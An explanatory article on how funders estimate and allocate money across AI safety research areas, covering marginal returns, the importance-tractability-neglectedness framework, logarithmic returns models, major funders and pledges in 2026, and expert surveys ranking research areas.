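# How to allocate AI safety research funding when returns are uncertain and change over time

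## What a return on safety research means and who allocates the money

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how to keep their goals in line with what people intend (alignment), examining their internal workings (interpretability) and building safeguards that hold even if a model works against its operators (AI control). Foundations, a few wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies pay for it. None of them can fund everything, so each has to compare how much good additional money would do in different kinds of work. This is hard because the harms that many of these funders most want to prevent, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, have never happened, and because AI changes fast enough to alter which work is useful.

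### Expected return

The expected return on a piece of safety work is its probability-weighted benefit divided by its cost. Where the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, the formula is:

expected return = (probability of catastrophe without the work − probability with it) ÷ cost

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing a technique that AI laboratories adopt, and that adoption would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. The expected reduction is 0.05 × 0.001, or five in 100,000, so the expected return is five in a million per million dollars. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, each million dollars would save 40,000 lives in expectation. With stakes this large, even small probabilities matter, and small errors in estimating them can change the result by thousands of lives.

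Nobody can observe the return on safety research directly. A vaccine trial compares infections in two groups, but funders can't compare our world with one in which they kept their money. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome fits a prior risk of 1% and a prior risk of 30% about equally well. Any estimate also depends on guesses that the research will succeed, that laboratories will use it, that it will work on models more capable than those in the original experiments, and that nobody else would have found it soon anyway. The return could even be negative. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, cites grantmakers who regret some grants as harmful, such as those for advocacy that provoked a political backlash or weak research that discredited a promising approach.

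Funders seldom put a number on the return. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They reserve rough calculations for sub-problems, such as the chance that a bill gets through Congress. In global health, by contrast, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, aims for each dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving that dollar to a person with an income of $50,000. It does not apply that multiplier to AI safety. 80,000 Hours infers that Coefficient's AI grants must be of roughly similar value, since it would otherwise not make them, but no one has measured this.

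### Average and marginal return

Average return is the total benefit from an area so far divided by the total spending so far. Marginal return is the benefit the next dollar adds. How they differ depends on the shape of the returns curve, which relates total spending on an area to total benefit. Most curves eventually flatten because the best projects and people get funded first, leaving weaker ones for later money. If benefit grows with the square root of spending, the marginal return is always half the average, and a donor who expected the next grant to match the average would overestimate its return by a factor of two. In a young area, the donor could instead underestimate it, because early money trains people and builds tools that make later money more productive.

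Much of the public case for AI safety philanthropy rests on its track record. 80,000 Hours cites the evaluation group METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, the MATS research fellowship, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state-level AI regulation. Because these examples were chosen after they had succeeded, they probably overstate the average return, and they are weak evidence about the next grant.

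In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, told outside donors that it could typically point them to work 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. It explained that Good Ventures declines some strong opportunities, that some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures' money, and that many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source, so an outside dollar can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. If this is right, the marginal return depends partly on who is giving, and the same project can be worth more to one donor than to another. However, the figure comes from an appeal for donors, with no published calculation, and predates a large increase in Coefficient's own spending.

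### The equal-marginal-return rule

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget among several areas whose returns curves all rise and gradually flatten. Economics textbooks give a simple rule for this case: the total benefit is greatest when the last dollar earns the same return in every area that receives money. Writing B₁(x₁) for the benefit from spending x₁ on the first area, and B₁′ for the slope of that curve, the condition is:

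B₁′(x₁) = B₂′(x₂) = … = λ

If the last dollar spent on interpretability had a higher expected return than the last dollar spent on model testing, moving a dollar from testing to interpretability would raise the total return. The funder could keep moving money until the two returns were equal. This common return, λ, is the funding bar, the lowest expected return at which the funder still makes a grant. An area where even the first dollar would return less than λ gets no funding.

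For example, suppose the first area yields 3√x units of benefit and the second yields √x, where x is the amount spent in millions of dollars, and the budget is $100 million. The slopes are equal when the first area gets nine times as much as the second, so the rule gives $90 million to the first and $10 million to the second, for a total benefit of 31.6 units. Putting everything into the first area yields 30 units, and an even split yields 28.3.

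The funder had to know both curves to get this far. If the first area were only twice as productive as the second, instead of three times, the right split would be 80 to 20. Real funders see at most one point on each curve, the level of spending already reached, and have to guess the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does at least ask for the right quantity. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, it bases grant sizes on "estimates of the marginal utility of granting to each organization" from Tallinn and his advisers. Even when these estimates are collected carefully, they are still opinions about a curve.

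The return curves also have to stay fixed while the money is being spent. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI capabilities was raising the returns to technical safety work, and in October 2025 it described itself as playing catch-up. New models had given researchers better tools, and more qualified people wanted to do the work. Timing can matter as much for a single grant. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major laboratory and had other job offers. Coefficient's seed money let them start an organisation, and she thought a slower response would probably have meant no grant.

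Finally, the rule assumes that one party controls the whole budget. With several funders, the marginal return on one funder's project depends on what the others are about to do. Each may leave a good project to the others, or several may rush to fill the same gap. 80,000 Hours argues that the first danger is real because philanthropy is not an efficient market and funders do miss promising projects. It concedes that there can also be adverse selection, where a proposal is still looking for money because other funders had good reasons to reject it. A new funder cannot easily tell whether others overlooked an unfunded project or rejected it for good reasons.

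### The allocators in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, set it up, and it also funds global health and animal welfare. Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, a figure it had not published. It plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. All donors together gave around $9 million in 2017.

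The Survival and Flourishing Fund works on a smaller scale and with a looser budget. Its rounds, listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, grew from $2.01 million in late 2019 to $19.86 million in the main round of 2024. The fund often exceeded its forecasts, and had expected to distribute only $5–15 million in that 2024 round. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists $34.92 million for 2025. For 2026 the fund estimated $20–40 million across all rounds, of which $6–12 million was for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. A funder who gives more when the proposals look good is closer to setting a standard and funding every proposal that meets it than to solving the textbook problem of dividing a fixed sum.

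The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, has far more capital than either. CNA's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* reports that a restructuring in 2025 gave it a 26% stake in the business, then worth $130 billion. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", as well as $25 billion in the long run for curing diseases and resilience. Safety research in the sense used here is only one part of the resilience programme, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Wojciech Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that programme. He writes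 that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one piece of a larger problem. Two funders can therefore report similar "safety" totals while funding quite different work.

Government funding comes mainly through the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Its Alignment Project has more than £27 million and made 60 grants in its first round. Part of that money is corporate, and Business Today (2026) reported in February that OpenAI would contribute $7.5 million.

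Laboratories also allocate resources to safety research, mostly staff time and computing capacity. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and significant compute, while independent researchers are better placed to explore new directions. The argument suits a company that wants to keep such work in-house, but the constraint is real. A foundation can pay a researcher's salary and still be unable to buy access to an unreleased model. Each laboratory also decides how much compute to give to safety, so outside funders cannot equalise marginal returns just by giving more money.

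80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropy spent under $5 billion on AI safety in total up to mid-2026. It bases this on Coefficient Giving's grants of more than $6 billion to all causes, over half of it outside AI safety, and on an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's money through 2024. Those figures alone imply a ceiling near $6 billion, so the $5 billion figure includes some judgement. An Associated Press report carried by KSL puts Coefficient's total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, which would raise the ceiling to about $8 billion by the same steps. The guide discloses that Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. For comparison, Coefficient put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023 alone, about twenty times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

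### Money pledged but not yet given

The sums now expected are much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces the charitable money tied to those shares and the conditions on it. The estimates below use different share prices.

| Source | Estimated value | Conditions |
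|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of shares) | $74 billion at $87.64 | No timetable for distribution |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at about $95 | Lock-up of up to 180 days for most holders |
| Company match on employees' pledges | $53 billion at about $95 | Paid in stock, so its value moves with the share price |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 | Not legally binding; lock-up of up to 365 days; recipients undecided |

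The founders' pledge shows how uncertain such numbers are. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at the last private share price. Four weeks later the pledge was worth $112 billion, about 40% more, solely because the company's valuation had risen. A fall in AI company shares would shrink it just as easily.

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year once both companies had gone public. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes his figure as a modelled projection that also depends on both IPOs. One year of such giving at $37 billion would be more than seven times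 what 80,000 Hours thinks philanthropy has ever spent on AI safety.

But these totals cover every cause, and nobody has committed them to safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep its own safety and interpretability research inside the company and wants the new fund for other kinds of giving, with AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Its other commitments so far also go mostly to other causes. Canelakes lists $200 million for labour-market effects, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, compared with $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. KSL describes how anti-poverty and animal charities are preparing for the money too. Even so, a small share would change the field. Three per cent of $37 billion is about $1.1 billion, roughly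 what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

A shortage of grantmakers can limit how much funding is given out. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when it hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Other major funders report the same shortage. Where grantmakers' time is the limit, a proposal that takes six weeks to vet needs a higher expected return than one that takes a day.

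## Estimating the return on a research area

To compare research areas, a funder needs to estimate the expected return on each. It can start with the whole problem and work down to the value of an extra dollar, or start with the dollar and estimate what researchers would produce with it and how much those results would reduce risk.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed the top-down method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving. *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked it out in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that version, in which each factor is a ratio, and calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

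| Factor | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | Good done ÷ % of problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would a given percentage increase in resources solve? | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | By what percentage would one more dollar increase the resources? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

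Multiplying the three gives:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase) × (% increase ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentage solved cancels between the first two ratios and the percentage increase between the last two, leaving the marginal return.

In a hypothetical research area, complete success would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the world spends $100 million a year, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $1 million would raise spending by 1% and solve 0.01% of the problem, lowering the risk by one in a million. To avoid multiplying such small numbers, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores. This area would get 14 for importance, 4 for tractability and 6 for neglectedness. The charity converts a total of 24 into a 0.00001% cut in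 existential risk per extra worker, which matches the dollar figure if a worker costs $100,000 a year. It calls these conversions extremely approximate and uses the scores only to compare problems.

The exact definitions matter because the words overlap in everyday use. Someone who asks loosely how tractable an area is will tend to think of easy projects that nobody has started. Those projects are still available because the area is neglected, so they count twice. If two areas are alike except that one gets a tenth of the money, the smaller one should get two extra points for neglectedness. If the scorer also gives it two extra points for tractability, it will look 100 times as good as the other instead of ten. Asking what doubling the resources would achieve avoids this, because the question takes the size of the field as given.

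A research area can also be penalised twice for indirect work, once in its neglectedness score and again in its tractability score. For example, AI companies train models to follow instructions because customers want that, and some of this work also helps safety. 80,000 Hours leaves indirect work out of the neglectedness score and lets it lower only the tractability score, reasoning that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

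Evaluators can also easily mismatch the factors when scoring a single research area, by defining the problem differently for each one. If the importance score covers every AI catastrophe but the neglectedness score covers only spending on interpretability, interpretability gets credit for a problem it could only partly solve. Even with matching definitions, narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones, since whoever defines the problem can leave out the less promising work.

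Most of the guesswork is in estimating tractability. 80,000 Hours once scored it qualitatively, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch to estimating what percentage of a problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. That might be 10–100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. For research that needs new techniques, the estimate is usually a judgement call, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

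Neglectedness is much easier to look up, which may be why people rely on it so much. Michael Dickens's review of AI safety focused on policy advocacy rather than technical research, mainly because advocacy was much more neglected, but also because other people knew the technical side better. *Against neglectedness* objects that a funder learns less from using neglectedness as a rule of thumb than from even a brief look at the area itself.

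### Following a grant to a lower risk

A chain model breaks the same quantity into the steps by which money might change the outcome:

risk reduction ÷ dollar = (research years ÷ dollar) × (useful results ÷ research year) × (chance that laboratories adopt a result) × (risk reduction ÷ adopted result)

The units cancel as before. The advantage is that people can check some of the links. The staff of a training programme, for example, know how much they spent and how many people attended, and can later find out how many became researchers.

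In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned models of the first link for programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. A professor's year counts as ten and a doctoral student's as a tenth. For each participant, the model adds up expected research over a 60-year horizon:

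QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. In the simplest case, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works from year 2 to year 60, and would have done nothing relevant without the programme. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each, 11.6 for all ten, and 58 per million dollars. The table shows how QARYs per million dollars change as the full model replaces these assumptions one group at a time.

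| Programme | Cost and numbers only | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, dropout and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, high-school students) | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (summer course, undergraduates) | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

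The last stage cuts the estimates by a factor of roughly 20 to 70, mainly because CAIS values research a year from now 20% less than research today. CAIS reasons that people who join a fast-growing subfield early have more influence over its direction. It acknowledges that others expect the most useful work to need more advanced models, which would favour later research.

As a baseline, CAIS estimated that spending $500,000 to move one talented scientist to safety work for a year would yield 170 QARYs per million dollars, less than the stipends and slightly more than the student group. This assumes the scientist has ten times average ability. A reader who ran the code behind *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* found an average ability of one and asked where the factor of ten came in. The published total of 84 QARYs for that scientist requires it. With average ability,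 the baseline would fall to about 17 QARYs per million dollars, below the summer course. CAIS describes its inputs as "first-pass guesses", most of them second-hand and made with little thought. Its main contribution was to publish these guesses so that readers could dispute them.

A cheap year of research isn't necessarily a good investment either. Sam Holton points out that many people go from one training programme, AI Safety Camp, to another, MATS. The programmes are complements, so their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable. He thinks the field is limited mainly by a shortage of people who can lead research. If so, money for beginners will produce little unless somebody also pays to develop leaders, and a funder can't estimate either programme's marginal return separately.

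Few models estimate the effect of research on risk, and those that do usually skip the intermediate steps. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* links the size of the workforce directly to risk, measured in microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. The model assumes that 100,000 people working on safety would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number. With 350 people in the field, one more career averts 0.2 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000), or about 49 microdooms. In April 2026, a participant in the discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* estimated that the field had around 2,000 people, which would reduce the result to about 9 microdooms. The participant also warned of "gigantic error bars" and expected some people's work to do net harm, though there was no agreement about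 whose work that was.

Multiplying the links together can give a wrong estimate even when each number looks reasonable. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* originally used the average impact of a researcher where it needed the marginal impact, and its author added a correction after a reader noticed. Correlated inputs are harder to spot. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an early calculator based on a method of Cotton-Barratt's. One reader objected that it treated two inputs as independent, the size of the field when advanced AI arrives and the number of extra researchers one recruit leads to, although both depend on how long the field has to grow.

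Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late. If it arrives soon, the field will have 100 people, and one recruit today will account for one of them. If it arrives late, the field will have 10,000 people, and that recruit will have led to 100 of them. The recruit accounts for 1% of the field in both cases. But multiplying the average number of people the recruit adds by the average share of the field that one person represents gives about 25%.

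A newer model shows how much an estimate can depend on a single input. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety* (Hazem, 2026) combined the level of AI risk, the tractability of the problem and the chance that someone else would have done the same work. Hazem corrected the post in May. He had attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%, and had cited a forecast that did not exist. He thinks he failed to check the number while using an AI model to find sources. In a calculation that multiplies by the probability of catastrophe, this error makes the result 33 times too small. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

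### Why returns might be logarithmic

Both methods need a returns curve to convert the value of doubling resources into the value of the next dollar. The curve is usually logarithmic, and the main argument for this comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considers a problem that stays entirely unsolved until total spending reaches some amount D, and is then completely solved. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest order of magnitude. As a test of whether D is this uncertain, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing it.

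With so little information, he spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible cost, m, to the highest, M. The chance of success by the time spending reaches x is then:

P(x) = ln(x/m) ÷ ln(M/m)

Its slope, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem, is:

P′(x) = 1 ÷ (x · ln(M/m))

Each doubling of total spending adds the same amount, ln 2 ÷ ln(M/m), to the chance of success, where m and M are the lowest and highest amounts that solving the problem could cost. If that range is $1 million to $10 billion, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. An extra $1 million has about a 1% chance of solving the problem when the field has already spent $10 million, and about a 0.1% chance when it has spent $100 million.

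Those chances apply before work begins. Once a field has spent x without success, costs below x are ruled out and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (x · ln(M/x)). The chance rises from 1.1% to 1.4% at $10 million and doubles to 0.22% at $100 million. Returns still diminish between those two points, but by a factor of less than seven instead of ten. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar answer from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. The chance per extra dollar is then α/x, where α describes how quickly the probability of larger values falls.

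Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to research fields, which contain many problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit, so returns are roughly logarithmic. This requires costs to span several orders of magnitude and harder problems to be no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers don't need to choose problems perfectly, because in his simulations returns stay close to logarithmic even when the field works on every problem in parallel, although they fall somewhat more slowly.

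The historical evidence is consistent with logarithmic returns but doesn't prove much. If returns are logarithmic and spending grows exponentially, output should grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries, and notes a similar one in American drug approvals, though he accepts that approvals may have slowed for other reasons. According to *Diminishing returns*, however, Dickens argues that work on existential risk, the relevant field here, shows no detectable diminishing returns. That is hard to reconcile with his preference for neglected areas, which makes most sense if returns diminish.

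Max Dalton considered the same question for a donor to a single organisation. His *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) distinguishes an organisation's true returns from the curves people use to model them. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017), which he wrote with Cotton-Barratt, argues that expected returns usually decline smoothly even if there is a hard limit, although charities often describe a "funding gap" as if money beyond some point achieved nothing. Returns decline smoothly because donors don't know exactly where the limit is, projects vary gradually in quality, and an organisation can save surplus money or use it to build capacity.

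According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Dalton also built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on AI safety. The model was meant to compare technical research with strategy research, but it suited technical projects better because they give clearer feedback.

### Two areas compared

Suppose the benefit from an area is a·ln(x), where x is total spending in millions of dollars and a measures how much the area matters. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, a/x. In the top-down method's terms, a combines importance and tractability, and 1/x is neglectedness.

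| | a | Spending so far | Marginal return per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 2 | $40 million | 2/40 = 0.05 |
| Area B | 1 | $5 million | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Doubling the money in A would do twice as much good as doubling the money in B, but it would cost eight times as much. B therefore ranks first, with a marginal return four times A's. It stays first until its spending reaches $20 million, when its marginal return falls to 1/20, equal to A's 0.05. The next $15 million should therefore all go to B, where it adds ln(20/5) = 1.39 units of benefit, compared with 2·ln(55/40) = 0.64 in A. After that, under the equal-marginal-return rule, A gets two dollars for every dollar that goes to B.

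The turning point depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the two marginal returns. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones, judged by the number of first-rate contributors. If B is a new field whose benefit grows with the square root of spending, with the same marginal return of 0.20 at $5 million, its marginal return doesn't fall to 0.05 until spending reaches $80 million. A funder comparing only today's returns would rank B first on either curve, but B should receive $15 million before A gets anything if growth is logarithmic, and $75 million if it follows the square root.

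### Thresholds, fixed costs and unfinished work

*Against neglectedness* argues that the top-down formula does not apply to causes where work does little good until it is complete. Suppose B is a single tool for verifying the behaviour of AI models. It is useless until finished, and its engineers are confident that it will cost $20 million in total. After the first $5 million, another $1 million achieves nothing by itself, but another $15 million would finish the tool. The marginal return of 0.20 would mislead a donor considering either amount. The useful figure is the value of the finished tool divided by the remaining $15 million, and a small donor should contribute only if others are likely to provide the rest.

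The logarithmic model can still apply to all-or-nothing work, and itself starts from a problem that pays off only when solved. A reader commenting on *Concave and convex altruism* points out that when the cost of such a project is uncertain, funding it has diminishing returns in expectation. The model works poorly when funders know roughly how much money the project needs to succeed.

Cotton-Barratt gives two cases of this kind. In the first, a project combines research of unknown difficulty with a routine part of known cost, such as building a computing cluster for the experiments. The project has no chance of success until spending covers the routine part, and a good chance soon afterwards. In the second, a slow method is sure to work at a known cost, but researchers might find a shortcut. Returns are roughly logarithmic while they look for the shortcut, then jump when spending reaches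 the cost of the slow method.

William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder (2022) replaced neglectedness with "leverage" for problems with constant or increasing returns. Leverage describes how existing work changes the value of additional work. *ITN framework* explains that leverage can account for earlier spending that makes the next dollar more valuable, whereas neglectedness would count that spending against the area.

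### When a few projects produce most of the value

These curves all describe expected benefit, which is an average over projects that may differ enormously in value. Many people in the field believe that project values are heavy-tailed, so a small share of projects produces most of the total. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. We would also expect heavy tails if a project's value is the product of its quality, its chance of adoption and its effect on risk, because the few projects that do well on all three will be far ahead of the rest.

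There is little direct evidence of how unevenly impact is distributed in AI safety. A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* points to citations, since most papers get very few and a handful get a great many. But citations measure attention, and a widely cited paper may not have made any model safer. The article itself assumes a Pareto distribution in which 10% of people account for 90% of the impact, so the figures it derives are not evidence for that distribution. If 350 people together lower the risk by ten percentage points, the median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, which is higher than the 269 averted by someone at the 90th percentile.

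If the assumption is right, past results are a poor guide to an area's average return. On a 90:10 split, the top 35 people avert about 2,570 microdooms each and the other 315 about 32. A funder who reviewed ten people at random would miss the top tenth about 35% of the time, and would then estimate an average of around 32 instead of 286. A larger sample may not give a reliable average either, because the article's percentiles fit a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.74, and the theoretical mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The average of 286 is finite only because the article fixed the total benefit in advance and divided it by 350.

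Heavy tails also weaken the case for a smooth returns curve. Cotton-Barratt's argument that a whole field has such a curve assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If one discovery is worth far more, total benefit jumps when somebody makes it, and he suggests treating the field as a single problem of unknown difficulty.

The marginal return depends on whether funders can recognise exceptional projects in advance. If they can, those projects already have money, and the next grant will probably return much less than the average grant. If they can't, each new grant is about as likely to fund an exceptional project as earlier ones were, and the marginal return stays close to the average as long as new proposals are as good as the old ones.

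## Ranking research areas by expert judgement

Funders who cannot measure the return on a research area can ask researchers to rate it. Ratings are quick to collect and can cover areas that nobody has modelled. Turning them into a ranking requires deciding how to combine them, and then working out whether differences in the ratings reflect the areas themselves or only who rated them.

### A survey of 105 research areas

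The broadest attempt came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. The team invited researchers who had first-authored papers they considered typical of each area, added other specialists, and later wrote to 45 more people in categories with few replies. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics.

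Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. For each area they then gave their agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing the economy more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey's "promise" score multiplies the two averages:

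promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The table gives the top six areas and three others, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
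| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Designing AI whose safety can be verified | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
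| 76 | Studying the geometry of the loss functions used in training | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Testing, monitoring and forecasting took most of the top places, and the theory of deep learning took most of the bottom ones. Security engineering scored high on importance but low on tractability. Respondents thought controlling access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was as important as testing for deception, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting several years. A funder with $100 million to spend might therefore rank access control far above its 44th place in the survey.

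The multiplication is also somewhat arbitrary. A rating of 5 means that someone strongly agrees with a statement, not that the area matters five times as much as one rated 1. Understanding how language models reason (5.00 × 3.50) and checking that interpretability methods work (4.38 × 4.00) tie at 17.5, but the answers give no reason to think that funding one would do as much good as funding the other.

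### Whether the gaps exceed the disagreement

O'Brien and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the ratings, roughly their average squared distance from the mean. On a five-point scale, the variance is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and about 4 if half choose 1 and half choose 5. For each research area, they average the variances for importance and tractability. By this measure, respondents agreed most about detecting hidden abilities (0.29) and least about designing AI whose safety can be verified (2.80).

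Whether a gap between two areas means anything also depends on how many people rated them. The standard error of an average, which shows how much it would typically vary if other similar people had answered, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of raters. If errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of a promise score is approximately:

√(T² × V_I/n_I + I² × V_T/n_T)

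Here I and T are the mean importance and tractability, V_I and V_T are their variances, and n_I and n_T are the numbers of raters. For detecting hidden abilities, which had the most raters and the most agreement, the standard error is 0.82. Two standard errors on either side of its score gives a range of about 17.0 to 20.2, which includes the scores of every area from third to sixteenth place. For designing verifiable AI, the same calculation gives a range of 8.1 to 18.1, which includes every area from tenth to 71st place.

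Most areas had fewer raters than these two. Of the 76 ranked areas, 29 had only three or four importance ratings, including eight of the top fifteen. Three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting new abilities, and all of them chose "strongly agree". If one of them had chosen "neutral" instead, the area would have come sixth.

The gap between the top and bottom of the list is much larger than these errors, so the survey is better evidence for broad groups than for an order within them. But even the broad groups are uncertain, because different people rated different areas. If the people who rated AI monitoring were more generous than those who rated deep-learning theory, monitoring would rank higher without anyone having compared the two. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a common measure of agreement about order, is 1 when all raters put the items in the same order and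 close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. It normally requires everyone to rank the same items, and respondents to this survey did not all rate the same areas.

Another 29 areas are missing from the ranking because fewer than three people rated their importance or tractability. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A funder working down the list would never reach these areas, even though they weren't left out for low scores.

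### A 2026 ranking of security projects

The closest thing to a repeat in 2026 covers only AI security, with a different list and a different method. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, combined three sources of information about 68 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop rated each project's importance, seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. Most of the authors work at RAND, an American research institute, or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They calculated:

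cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides a project's value equally among the existing efforts and one new one. This accounts for neglectedness, which the 2025 survey didn't ask about. The estimated value of another effort is roughly inversely proportional to the number of existing efforts, much as it would be under logarithmic returns. However, the formula counts a small team and a national programme as one effort each, and the researchers could find few of the efforts that companies and governments keep private.

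Importance and cost-effectiveness gave very different rankings. The last column below is importance divided by cost-effectiveness, which shows how heavily the formula penalised each project for effort and crowding.

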